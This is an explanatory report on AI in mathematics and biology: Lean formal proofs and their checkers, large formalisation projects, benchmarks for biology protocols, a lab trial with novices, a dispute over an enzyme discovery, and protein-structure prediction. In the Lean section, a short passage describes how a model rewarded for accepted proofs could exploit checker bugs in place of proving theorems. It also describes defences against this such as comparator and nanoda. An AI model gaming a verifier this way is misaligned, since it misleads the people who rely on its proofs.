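*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture article on geometry, explains why formal proof suits AI. An AI system starts with a statement and searches for correct intermediate statements until it reaches the theorem, with Lean as "an incorruptible referee". Developers can reward a model each time Lean accepts a proof, so the model can train on many problems without a person marking the answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained this way. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although people had translated the problems into formal language for them.

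Formal proofs can also help a model search for new results. Anthropic says Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

But the proof checker itself can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no gaps, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers published a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. Three days before the disproof appeared, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Lean (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin working with GPT-5.6 Sol.

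Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs. A model rewarded for every accepted proof could learn to exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a stricter check for both. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. Comparator can also run the proof through nanoda, an independently written checker. A proof exploiting Kumar's bug could get past comparator when comparator used only Lean's kernel. Nanoda did not have this bug, though Lean (2026) notes that Kumar also found a way to exploit a different one in nanoda at the same time. Two independent checkers are very unlikely to miss the same accidental error, but a determined attack might get past both.

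### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can verify an AI system's work when the system searches for a proof of a formal statement or translates a human proof into Lean. It cannot verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a third task, translating the statement faithfully, has no automatic check.

Division by zero shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a student asks whether any positive number *x* satisfies

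(*x*² − 4) / (*x* − 2) = 0

No positive solution exists, because the fraction equals *x* + 2 wherever it is defined, and *x* + 2 is positive when *x* is. But Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. At *x* = 2 the fraction becomes 0/0, so Lean will accept a proof that a positive solution exists. Although the proof is valid, the statement should have included the condition that *x* is not 2.

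The definition doesn't create a contradiction, although it looks reckless, and Wayne notes that many proof assistants use it. It also saves work when users apply rules such as (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c*, which Kevin Buzzard gives as the standard example in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023). In Lean, they don't first have to prove that *c* is not zero. Lean similarly sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0.

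Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. If a translator writes in one place that a fluid has positive viscosity and in another that its viscosity is zero, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about that fluid, and the theorem will be true only because no such fluid exists.

Errors of this kind do the most damage in the final statement. If an intermediate statement is too weak or applies to nothing, the next step of the proof will fail, and somebody will notice. A reader who trusts the checkers therefore needs to study only the final statement and the definitions it uses. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement is one line about whole numbers, but takes much longer for a paper that introduces ten new definitions.

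Software can make this reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the original paper and marks any that the paper left implicit. The author can then check the assumptions one by one without reading the Lean proof.

### From competition problems to Fermat

PutnamBench consists of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. People have already written the statements in Lean, so it only tests whether AI can find proofs. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from January 2026:

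| System | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT (2025) | 7 | 1% |
| GPT-5, limited to ten tool calls | 28 | 4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 13% |
| Seed-Prover | 329 | 49% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 86% |
| Aleph Prover, up to $100 a problem | 500 | 74% |
| Aleph Prover, up to $1,400 a problem | 668 | 99% |

The best system saturated PutnamBench at an average cost of $68 a problem, or about $46,000 for the whole set. Systems still differed in how well they proved harder theorems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition but only 10 of the 23 theorems in another benchmark, FormalQualBench.

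The ProofNet benchmark (2023) pairs undergraduate problems in English with Lean versions, so researchers can also use it to test translation. Translation is harder to score automatically because two correct translations may look quite different. *AutoformBench* (2026) is closer to research because the agent has to build any theory that Mathlib lacks. If an agent gives up before using a tenth of its budget, the software sends it a message saying that it has not worked hard enough.

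Whole projects are better evidence than benchmarks of what AI can do for mathematicians. Four from 2026 show how quickly the scale grew:

- In March, *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) reported on an open conjecture about plasmas. One AI model proved it, and others translated the proof into Lean.
- In April, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) described a similar project with a longer proof.
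- In August, Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2.
- In October, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, presented a formal proof that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is equivalent to a sphere.

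| Project | Lines of Lean | Time | Reported cost | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma conjecture | Over 10,000 | Days | $200 | One mathematician supervised and wrote no code |
| April conjecture | About 19,000 | One week | Part of three $200-a-month subscriptions | Reviewed a simplified version of the statement |
| Fermat | 13 million | 11 days | Not published | Wrote the one-line statement and occasionally set priorities |
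| Poincaré | 3.2 million | Just over two weeks, after about four months of preparation | $25,000 | Planned the proof, reviewed statements and filled gaps |

An experienced person writes an estimated 150–250 lines of Lean a day. At that rate, the Poincaré proof would take one expert more than 50 years. That figure exaggerates the time saved, because a person would probably write a much shorter proof, but no plausible correction would reduce it to a few weeks.

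### What people contributed

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote none of the mathematics for the Fermat proof except the statement of the theorem. But the AI agents that wrote the rest followed a detailed human account of the proof and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me (DAPLab, 2026), a platform from a Columbia University group. It records how thousands of intermediate theorems depend on one another. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early.

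Zhang and colleagues needed more human help, partly because Mathlib lacked much of the required geometry. Between May and August they formalised background material from textbooks, which went slowly. In September they started again with 90 milestones, each with an exact statement and a list of the results it relied on. Mathematicians reviewed these statements before or while the agents worked on the proofs. Different groups of agents could then work in parallel without adopting incompatible definitions.

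The agents still got stuck on gaps in the mathematics. For one estimate of how a space curves, they had a theorem about complete spaces but needed a version that worked on part of a space. A mathematician identified the missing argument and gave them references. In another case, a statement about deforming loops left out the assumption that a surface connected the loops at the start.

Epoch AI's forecast was much too cautious about translating proofs, because agents could already translate book-length proofs in 2026. Help with rough sketches is harder to judge, since both famous theorems had detailed published proofs and the Poincaré agents had trouble where their sources had gaps. In the plasma project, AI went from an open conjecture to a checked proof within days, but the supervisor still had to make sure the agents did not change the meaning of the theorem. Zhang and colleagues expect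 future models to do more of the preparation too.

### Gaps, readability and cost

Mathlib contains only a small fraction of known mathematics, and a result that takes one sentence on paper can require a lot of code in Lean. Morgan and Tian, whose book Zhang and colleagues followed, mention a classical fact about three-dimensional spaces in an opening footnote. The agents needed about 650,000 lines of code to formalise it and its supporting theory. Roughly 48% of the Poincaré code is background of this kind, which other projects could in principle reuse.

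In practice, reuse takes further work. The Fermat code is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, and Anthropic does not maintain it. Zhang and colleagues plan to turn their code into a proper library, which means removing duplicates, making definitions more general and writing documentation. If nobody does this, each new project will have to rebuild much of the same theory. AI may make that feasible, but it would fit poorly with a science that depends on shared results.

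Nobody will read 13 million lines of Lean to learn number theory. Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof himself and confirmed that it passed the checks. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he says that mathematically the proof "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was proved. He has a £1 million grant to spend five years on his own formalisation, which will add to Mathlib and produce a guide that people can explore. He expects to continue, since Anthropic is unlikely to write such a guide. Formal proofs could still contain new ideas. The Poincaré agents did not always follow the book, and Zhang and colleagues want to find out whether any of the agents' departures from it are useful.

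Formalising the existing literature would be expensive but not absurdly so. At $200 a paper, as in the plasma project, formalising all 476,000 papers in Epoch AI's offline library would cost about $95 million. At $25,000 a paper, as in the Poincaré project, it would cost about $12 billion. The actual cost would depend on how far later formalisations can build on earlier ones. People would also have to check the statements, which would take about 2,000 person-years at one working day per paper, although the papers' authors could share the work.

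People are already falling behind on this check. By July 2026, a project in theoretical economics had produced nearly a million lines of Lean and completely formalised 20 papers. Lean had checked the proofs and a language model had reviewed the statements, but *EconCSLib* (2026) says people had not yet confirmed that the translations were right, which it calls the "expensive" part.

Formalizing a paper can uncover mistakes. When the *PaperFormalizer* team ran their system on one of their own papers, it proved 20 of the 29 results and showed that two others were false and could not be repaired, though neither was a main result. Buzzard thinks such tools will expose incomplete arguments in number theory, where authors sometimes rely on facts "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. Referees could then spend their time on whether a paper is interesting, because Lean accepts any theorem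 with a correct proof, even a trivial or pointless one.

### Could other sciences use the same check?

Theoretical work in other sciences often consists of deductions from stated assumptions, and Lean can check those. Physicists have their own Lean library, PhysLean. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) cites a case in which formalising a particle physics model revealed an error in the published literature. A checked derivation shows that the conclusion follows from the model, but experiments are still needed to test whether nature behaves like the model.

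Verified code could be useful to many more scientists. To verify code, a programmer writes a specification, an exact description of what the program should do, and then proves that the program meets it. Companies already do this for narrow purposes. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that automatic solvers run a billion times a day as part of the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service. These solvers handle only statements in a simple logical language. Proof assistants can express far more but have been notoriously difficult to use, and AI agents could make them much easier.

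A scientist might specify that a program analysing a clinical trial must count each patient identifier no more than once in the average. An agent could then write the program and prove that it meets this requirement for every possible dataset, whereas ordinary tests check only the cases somebody thought of. But if a hospital had registered one patient under two identifiers, the program would still count that person twice, as the specification allows. A proof about exact numbers may also not hold for the rounded numbers that computers use.

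Scientists would therefore have to check specifications as carefully as mathematicians check statements. Mathematicians have had centuries to agree on their definitions, but a laboratory may have to decide for the first time what counts as an outlier, a failed culture or a missing measurement. If it chooses wrongly, a verified program could still give the wrong answer. Formal checking would help most with code that many laboratories share and whose purpose is easy to state, such as statistical routines and equation solvers. It would help least with a script that one scientist writes to explore a new dataset, when the specification is still changing.

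## Biology protocols: do good answers lead to good experiments?

Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, but biologists can fully test a laboratory procedure only by carrying it out, because whether it works depends on the enzymes, the cells and the person doing it. This is slow and expensive, so most of the evidence about AI in biology comes from written questions and answers.

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that AI systems would be able to answer open-ended questions about biology protocols by 2030. It extrapolated, with wide uncertainty, from the record scores on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures. At the time, it described AI in biology research as mostly an "expressive but error-prone search engine for specialist knowledge". AI systems could fulfil the forecast without helping anyone do a better experiment.

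### A reaction with a wrong temperature

A protocol is a written procedure for an experiment. Like a recipe, it lists materials, amounts, temperatures and times in order, and leaves out much that a trained person already knows.

Suppose a protocol copies a stretch of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). A machine heats the sample to 95 °C, which separates the two strands of DNA. It then cools the sample to 58 °C so primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts, can attach to the strands. At 72 °C, an enzyme builds each strand's missing half. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles could turn one molecule into about a billion.

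An expert might turn this into a ProtocolQA question by changing 58 °C to 80 °C. The primers would no longer attach, so the enzyme would have nothing to extend. The question would include the altered protocol, report that the scientist found no copied DNA, and ask what to change. The correct answer would be to lower the second temperature.

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology tests that uses multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark. In the PCR example, the options might be to lower the second temperature, double the enzyme, lengthen the copying step or use a fresh tube. These options would give an AI system that had overlooked the temperature a reason to check it, and the system could also guess.

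Without answer options, the system has to find the fault among all the steps, and a failed PCR has many ordinary causes, such as damaged primers or an inactive enzyme. For *LABBench2*, an update to LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore asked question writers to plant errors that would clearly ruin the experiment. They also tell models to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several. This makes marking fairer but the task less realistic, since a scientist with a failed experiment would often prefer a short list of possible causes, starting with the easiest to rule out.

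### Four tests of desk research

Epoch AI also considered three other benchmarks, which test different parts of a biologist's desk work:

| Benchmark | What the AI system has to do | Trend in 2025, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix a protocol that gave a bad result | Steady progress |
| BioLP-bench | Find the step that contains a serious planted mistake | Steady progress |
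| LitQA | Find a particular research paper and answer a question from its full text | Steady progress |
| BixBench | Analyse biological data and reach the conclusion that scientists reached | No clear progress yet |

Human experts scored 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 81%. On BioLP-bench, people scored 38% and o1-preview scored 36%. The two human scores are hard to compare because PhD-level scientists took ProtocolQA and graduate students took BioLP-bench. But o1-preview roughly matched people on both tests a year before Epoch AI made its forecast. "Solving" BioLP-bench would mean far outperforming the people who took it, and a system could be useful well before then.

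In June 2026, OpenAI was still using an open-ended ProtocolQA as one of its checks for biological and chemical risks (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026), since a model that can repair a protocol for a scientist might also repair one for someone who intends harm. OpenAI trained this model further in biology and offers it only to approved scientists, research institutes and government partners. If other companies do the same, many laboratories may not have access to the best biology assistants.

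BixBench scores have changed the most. In April 2026, the first GPT-Rosalind model scored about 75%. By May, two agents running on Claude Opus models had reached 83.3% on a human-verified subset of the questions, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Quantitative reasoning and autonomous analysis on BixBench Human Verified-50*. The scores are not directly comparable, but both are high for a benchmark on which Epoch AI had seen no clear trend eight months earlier, and extrapolation cannot predict such sudden progress.

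### Harder versions of the same work

AI systems have also done very well on parts of LAB-Bench, so Laurent and colleagues made the tasks more realistic. LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, and models' accuracy on it was 26–46% lower than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. Models could read a figure well when given it, but did much worse when they first had to find the right paper and figure. They also made mistakes with long DNA sequences, where one wrong letter can spoil the result. Letting the models run code helped a lot with sequences, which biologists also use software to handle.

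Liu, Ho and colleagues point out in *LifeSciBench* that most biology benchmarks consist of narrow knowledge questions, whereas real research is often ambiguous. Two benchmarks from August 2026 use tasks closer to those a scientist might give an assistant.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, an average of 67 gigabytes each, along with the research question and instructions about which methods to use. The agents had to produce 138 tables and other results, which a program compared with the published ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of them closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

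Agents did far worse on studies with more data, averaging 0.36 on those with less than 100 gigabytes and 0.10 on larger ones. The worst attempts often ended too early or kept repeating a failed command. Some failures were less serious. Claude Opus 5, for example, lost points on three studies because it put results in the wrong format. Koch and colleagues say that the individual analyses are comparable to those that challenged models in the original BixBench a year earlier, and that agents can now complete many of them in sequence. But people had already chosen the question and the methods, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could plan a study.

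The other benchmark, *BenchBench-Protocol*, tests whether AI can adapt a protocol to a new purpose. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, a laboratory software platform, for their own experiments. They turned the changes into 149 tasks, each with weighted criteria. An answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion.

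Suppose a scientist wants to use the PCR protocol to copy a much longer piece of DNA. The criteria might be to lengthen the copying step (weight 3), choose an enzyme suited to long pieces (weight 2) and change how the scientist checks the product (weight 1). An answer that fully meets the first, partly meets the second and omits the third gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 of 12 points, or 67%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Claude Opus 5's score would rise to about 75% if someone could always pick the best of ten of its answers. Models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at answering questions that depended on practical experience, such as knowing which of several possible fixes an expert would try first.

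No human experts took the test, so it is unclear how far 59.2% is from a good biologist's score. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks and did not let the models ask questions, as a colleague normally would before changing someone's protocol. Another AI model marked the answers, and nobody tried them in a laboratory.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

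Participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and assembling DNA. Together they modelled a workflow that has both medical and harmful uses, because the trial was mainly about biosecurity. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

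| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Access to AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core sequence. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where more of the AI group succeeded, and they did so about six days earlier. But the difference in success rates among all participants could be due to chance (*P* = 0.059). It was statistically significant among people who attended regularly (*P* = 0.025), although excluding dropouts could make the two groups less comparable.

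Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would succeed without AI, the central estimate is that 28 would succeed with it. The interval runs from 15 to 52, so AI might moderately reduce success, have no effect or greatly increase it. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

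The trial is also weak evidence that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further before they failed, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This could matter to a beginner who has more than eight weeks, but an unfinished experiment is of little use to anyone else.

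### Why good answers did not help more

The models often gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. They did worse on DNA assembly, where they frequently gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Laurent and colleagues later found that newer models also had trouble with exact sequences. A beginner is unlikely to notice such a mistake before the experiment fails.

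Some of the missing knowledge may be hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. The models could also look at photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded any. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

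A trained biologist would probably use the same models differently. An expert can reject a wrong answer, ask a more precise question and carry out a step that the model describes badly. But experts also need less help, and a suggestion that saves a beginner a week might save an expert no time. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down programmers who knew their projects well, so expertise does not always increase the benefit. We cannot tell from the trial of beginners whether experts would benefit more or less.

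It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the last week. Newer agents can run sequence software and check their own designs, which should reduce the errors that hurt participants most. Better text may help less with tasks that depend on seeing and handling cells. A randomised trial with experienced scientists and current agents would be much more informative about research, especially if it measured how many experiments they needed to reach a result.

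### Experiments that AI proposed

Without such a trial, the main evidence about trained researchers comes from demonstrations. These have no comparison group, and companies usually publish only the successful ones.

Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini, in February 2025. After a scientist describes a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and the system ranks them by comparing them in pairs. In a test on leukaemia, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against the disease. Specialists selected some of these, and laboratory staff tested them on cancer cells. Several slowed the cells' growth, which is a useful first check but far from proof that a drug helps patients.

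In another test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already worked out the answer in the laboratory but had not published it. The system ranked the same explanation first. This is impressive, but the researchers had chosen a question they knew had an answer, and they had published some of the groundwork in 2023. Their years of experiments also allowed them to recognise the correct hypothesis.

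Agents can do more of the work when robots run the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. People set the goal of making a protein more cheaply without using living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the system made the protein for 40% less than the best earlier method. Staff still had to handle materials and help improve the procedures, and the result applied to one protein.

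This success resembles those in AI research, where agents also do best when they have a clear score and can make many quick attempts. This approach suits experiments that fit in small wells on a plastic plate and finish within hours, but not month-long animal studies.

In other projects, AI has helped interpret results as well as propose experiments. Koch and colleagues describe Robin, which proposed a treatment for an eye disease over several rounds of laboratory work, and Kosmos, which produced seven discoveries from existing data. Three of the seven reproduced findings that scientists had already made but had not published or had only posted as preprints. These rediscoveries are good evidence that the analysis was sound, but weaker evidence that AI can find things scientists would otherwise miss.

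### Who discovered the enzymes?

A dispute about Anthropic's new biology laboratory centres on the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) claims that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines an unusual reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating pattern of DNA next to the enzyme's gene. The layout resembles CRISPR, which scientists also first noticed as a strange repeat.

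Anthropic's scientists chose the general subject. They asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, or up to 20,000 agent-hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes, from which Anthropic got a shortlist of 20, and one agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that people did all the laboratory work.

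Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. Amodei wrote that they might represent a new way to edit genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were very interesting but do not demonstrate gene editing. The work had not gone through peer review. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own announcement.

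Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had also used Claude extensively and shared this research with it. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of manuscripts about the enzymes, and that he worries Anthropic used them to train later models.

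Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team could not see them. The first statement is compatible with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished. Outsiders cannot easily check the other two. Mestre's group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself, so the agents could plausibly have rediscovered the system independently. Buckmaster and Alpöge's allegations against OpenAI raised much the same question in mathematics, and it will probably recur while scientists discuss unpublished ideas with models that companies also use for their own research.

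If Mestre is right about the overlap, his work makes the finding more credible but less new. Comparing his four years with Claude's 21 hours would be misleading, because he was studying the enzymes and the agents only had to find them. The episode may still change how biologists work with AI. Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and switching to other models.

To learn what the enzymes do, scientists will have to make them, change them and observe the effects in living bacteria. Anthropic's staff do this work by hand for now, but the laboratory is studying whether AI can control its robots with minimal human involvement.

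## Molecules and medicines: what prediction can and cannot shorten

Besides general-purpose assistants, biologists use specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict the shapes of molecules and how they fit together. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. If chemists could reliably predict how a molecule would fit a protein, they would have to make and test far fewer molecules.

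In 2025, Epoch AI expected AI systems to solve PoseBusters, a benchmark for predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, within a few years. It expected reliable predictions for arbitrary pairs of proteins to take longer, but was unsure how much. It thought AI was unlikely to lead to approved drugs by 2030, because trials and approval typically take eight years.

### From a sequence to a structure

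A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict this shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it, called a ligand. They work roughly like this:

1. The user enters the protein's sequence, with one letter for each amino acid, and describes the ligand's atoms and bonds in a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO`, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen (the hydrogens are implied).
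2. Software finds related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, the amino acids there probably touch, as *ZEPPI* explains. For instance, a larger amino acid at one position may fit only if its neighbour is smaller.
3. The model starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them, in stages, towards an arrangement like those in its training data.
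4. It usually repeats this to produce 25 candidate structures, each with a confidence score.

*Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* finds that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on having many related sequences, whereas Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not.

A co-folding model will place a ligand on any protein the user enters, even if the two never bind in reality. In one experiment, researchers altered proteins to fill the binding site, and models still put the ligand there with high confidence.

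### What counts as a correct fit

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, collected 308 complexes of proteins and ligands whose structures scientists had determined by experiment. To score a prediction, a program measures how far each of the ligand's *n* atoms is from its true position and calculates the root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*)

The usual limit on RMSD is 2 ångströms (Å), slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. If all 20 atoms of a ligand are 1 Å out of place, the RMSD is 1 Å and the prediction passes. If 16 atoms are exactly right and the other four are 5 Å out of place, the RMSD is 2.2 Å and it fails.

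The predicted molecule must also be physically possible. The program's checks include whether bonds have plausible lengths, whether certain rings are flat to within 0.25 Å and whether the ligand overlaps with the protein. These checks greatly affected the results when Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five deep-learning methods in 2023. None beat conventional docking programs, which search for a good fit using approximate rules of physics.

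Co-folding models now generally do better than docking, but they still make physical errors. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that 23% of predictions from four models put the ligand too close to the protein, and 16% had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. A version of Boltz-1 that steers atoms away from impossible positions fixed most of these errors.

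Solving the PoseBusters benchmark would no longer prove much about how well a model can make predictions for new drugs. The benchmark came out in August 2023 and uses structures released since 2021. Boltz-2 was trained on structures released up to June 2023, so its training data probably includes many of the answers.

### Molecules unlike the training data

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to test whether four co-folding models can handle unfamiliar cases. It uses 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. For each structure, they looked for the training example that most closely matched its ligand, its pocket and the way the ligand sat in the pocket. All four models became less accurate as this similarity fell. The models usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand wrongly inside it. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models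 largely memorise ligand positions.

More data of the same kind may not solve this. Boltz-2 had more than 25,000 additional structures to learn from, which made more of the test cases familiar but didn't seem to help with the unfamiliar ones. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested newer models on the 90 least familiar ligands. AlphaFold 3 got the most right, 26, followed by ESMFold2 with 25, Protenix with 19 and OpenDDE with 14. A new technique raised OpenDDE's score to 22.

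*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The team compared predictions with 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a part of a coronavirus protein that they are trying to block. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a docking program placed 40%, even though it was the only one given the protein's structure. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend noticeably on how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

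The two studies measure similarity differently, which may explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues also compared how ligands sit in the pocket. A molecule with a new structure can still attach in a familiar way. Many of the Mac1 ligands attach to the protein at the same few points, and up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules were public before the models' training data ended. Drug companies often test hundreds of variants against one well-studied protein, so the models should be useful to them. The models are likely to be less reliable for a molecule that attaches in a way nobody has seen before.

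Even on Mac1, the models missed changes in the protein itself. Twenty ligands held open a loop that is normally closed, and AlphaFold 3 did not predict the open loop for any of them.

Chemists also need to know how tightly a molecule binds, which is harder to predict than its position. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between co-folding models' predictions and measured binding strength, but guessing the average strength for the protein's family gives 0.56. A simple model given no information about the molecule reached about 0.65 on familiar protein families and at most 0.33 on new ones. High scores on such tests can therefore come mostly from recognising the protein.

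### Which proteins attach to each other?

Proteins also attach to other proteins, and many diseases involve these interactions. Humans have roughly 20,000 kinds of protein, which makes about 200 million possible pairs. Only a small share of these pairs interact, so even with an accurate test, most positive results are false.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200,000 of the 200 million pairs interact. A test finds all of them and wrongly says yes to 1% of the rest:

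| | Pairs | Test says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Interact | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Do not interact | 199,800,000 | 1,998,000 |
| Total | 200,000,000 | 2,198,000 |

Only 200,000 of the test's 2,198,000 positive results are correct, or about 9%. To raise that share to 90%, the test could wrongly accept only about one in 9,000 of the pairs that don't interact.

Scores from balanced datasets don't show this problem. *Amalgamation of 3D structure and sequence information for protein–protein interaction prediction* (2020) describes a model whose positive predictions were 98% correct, but 71% of the pairs in its dataset interacted. With the same error rates on the 200 million pairs above, about 2% of its positive predictions would be correct.

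Researchers can reduce false alarms by accepting only the strongest predictions. In *Computing the human interactome*, Zhang, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) screened 200 million pairs of human proteins and predicted 18,316 interactions, 5,578 of them new. They expect 90% of the predictions to be real. The list gives biologists useful candidates to test, but if 200,000 pairs really interact, it contains only about 8% of them.

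Another approach is to discard unlikely pairs first. Schmid, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions*, used a fast program to rank all 200 million pairs by what biologists already know about the proteins, and ran a version of AlphaFold on the top 1.6 million. If the first step kept all 200,000 interacting pairs in the example, and the test had a 1% false-positive rate, its positive results would be right 93% of the time. In practice it would do worse, because the first step would lose some interacting pairs and keep the most convincing false ones. Ranking pairs by existing knowledge may also favour proteins that biologists have already studied.

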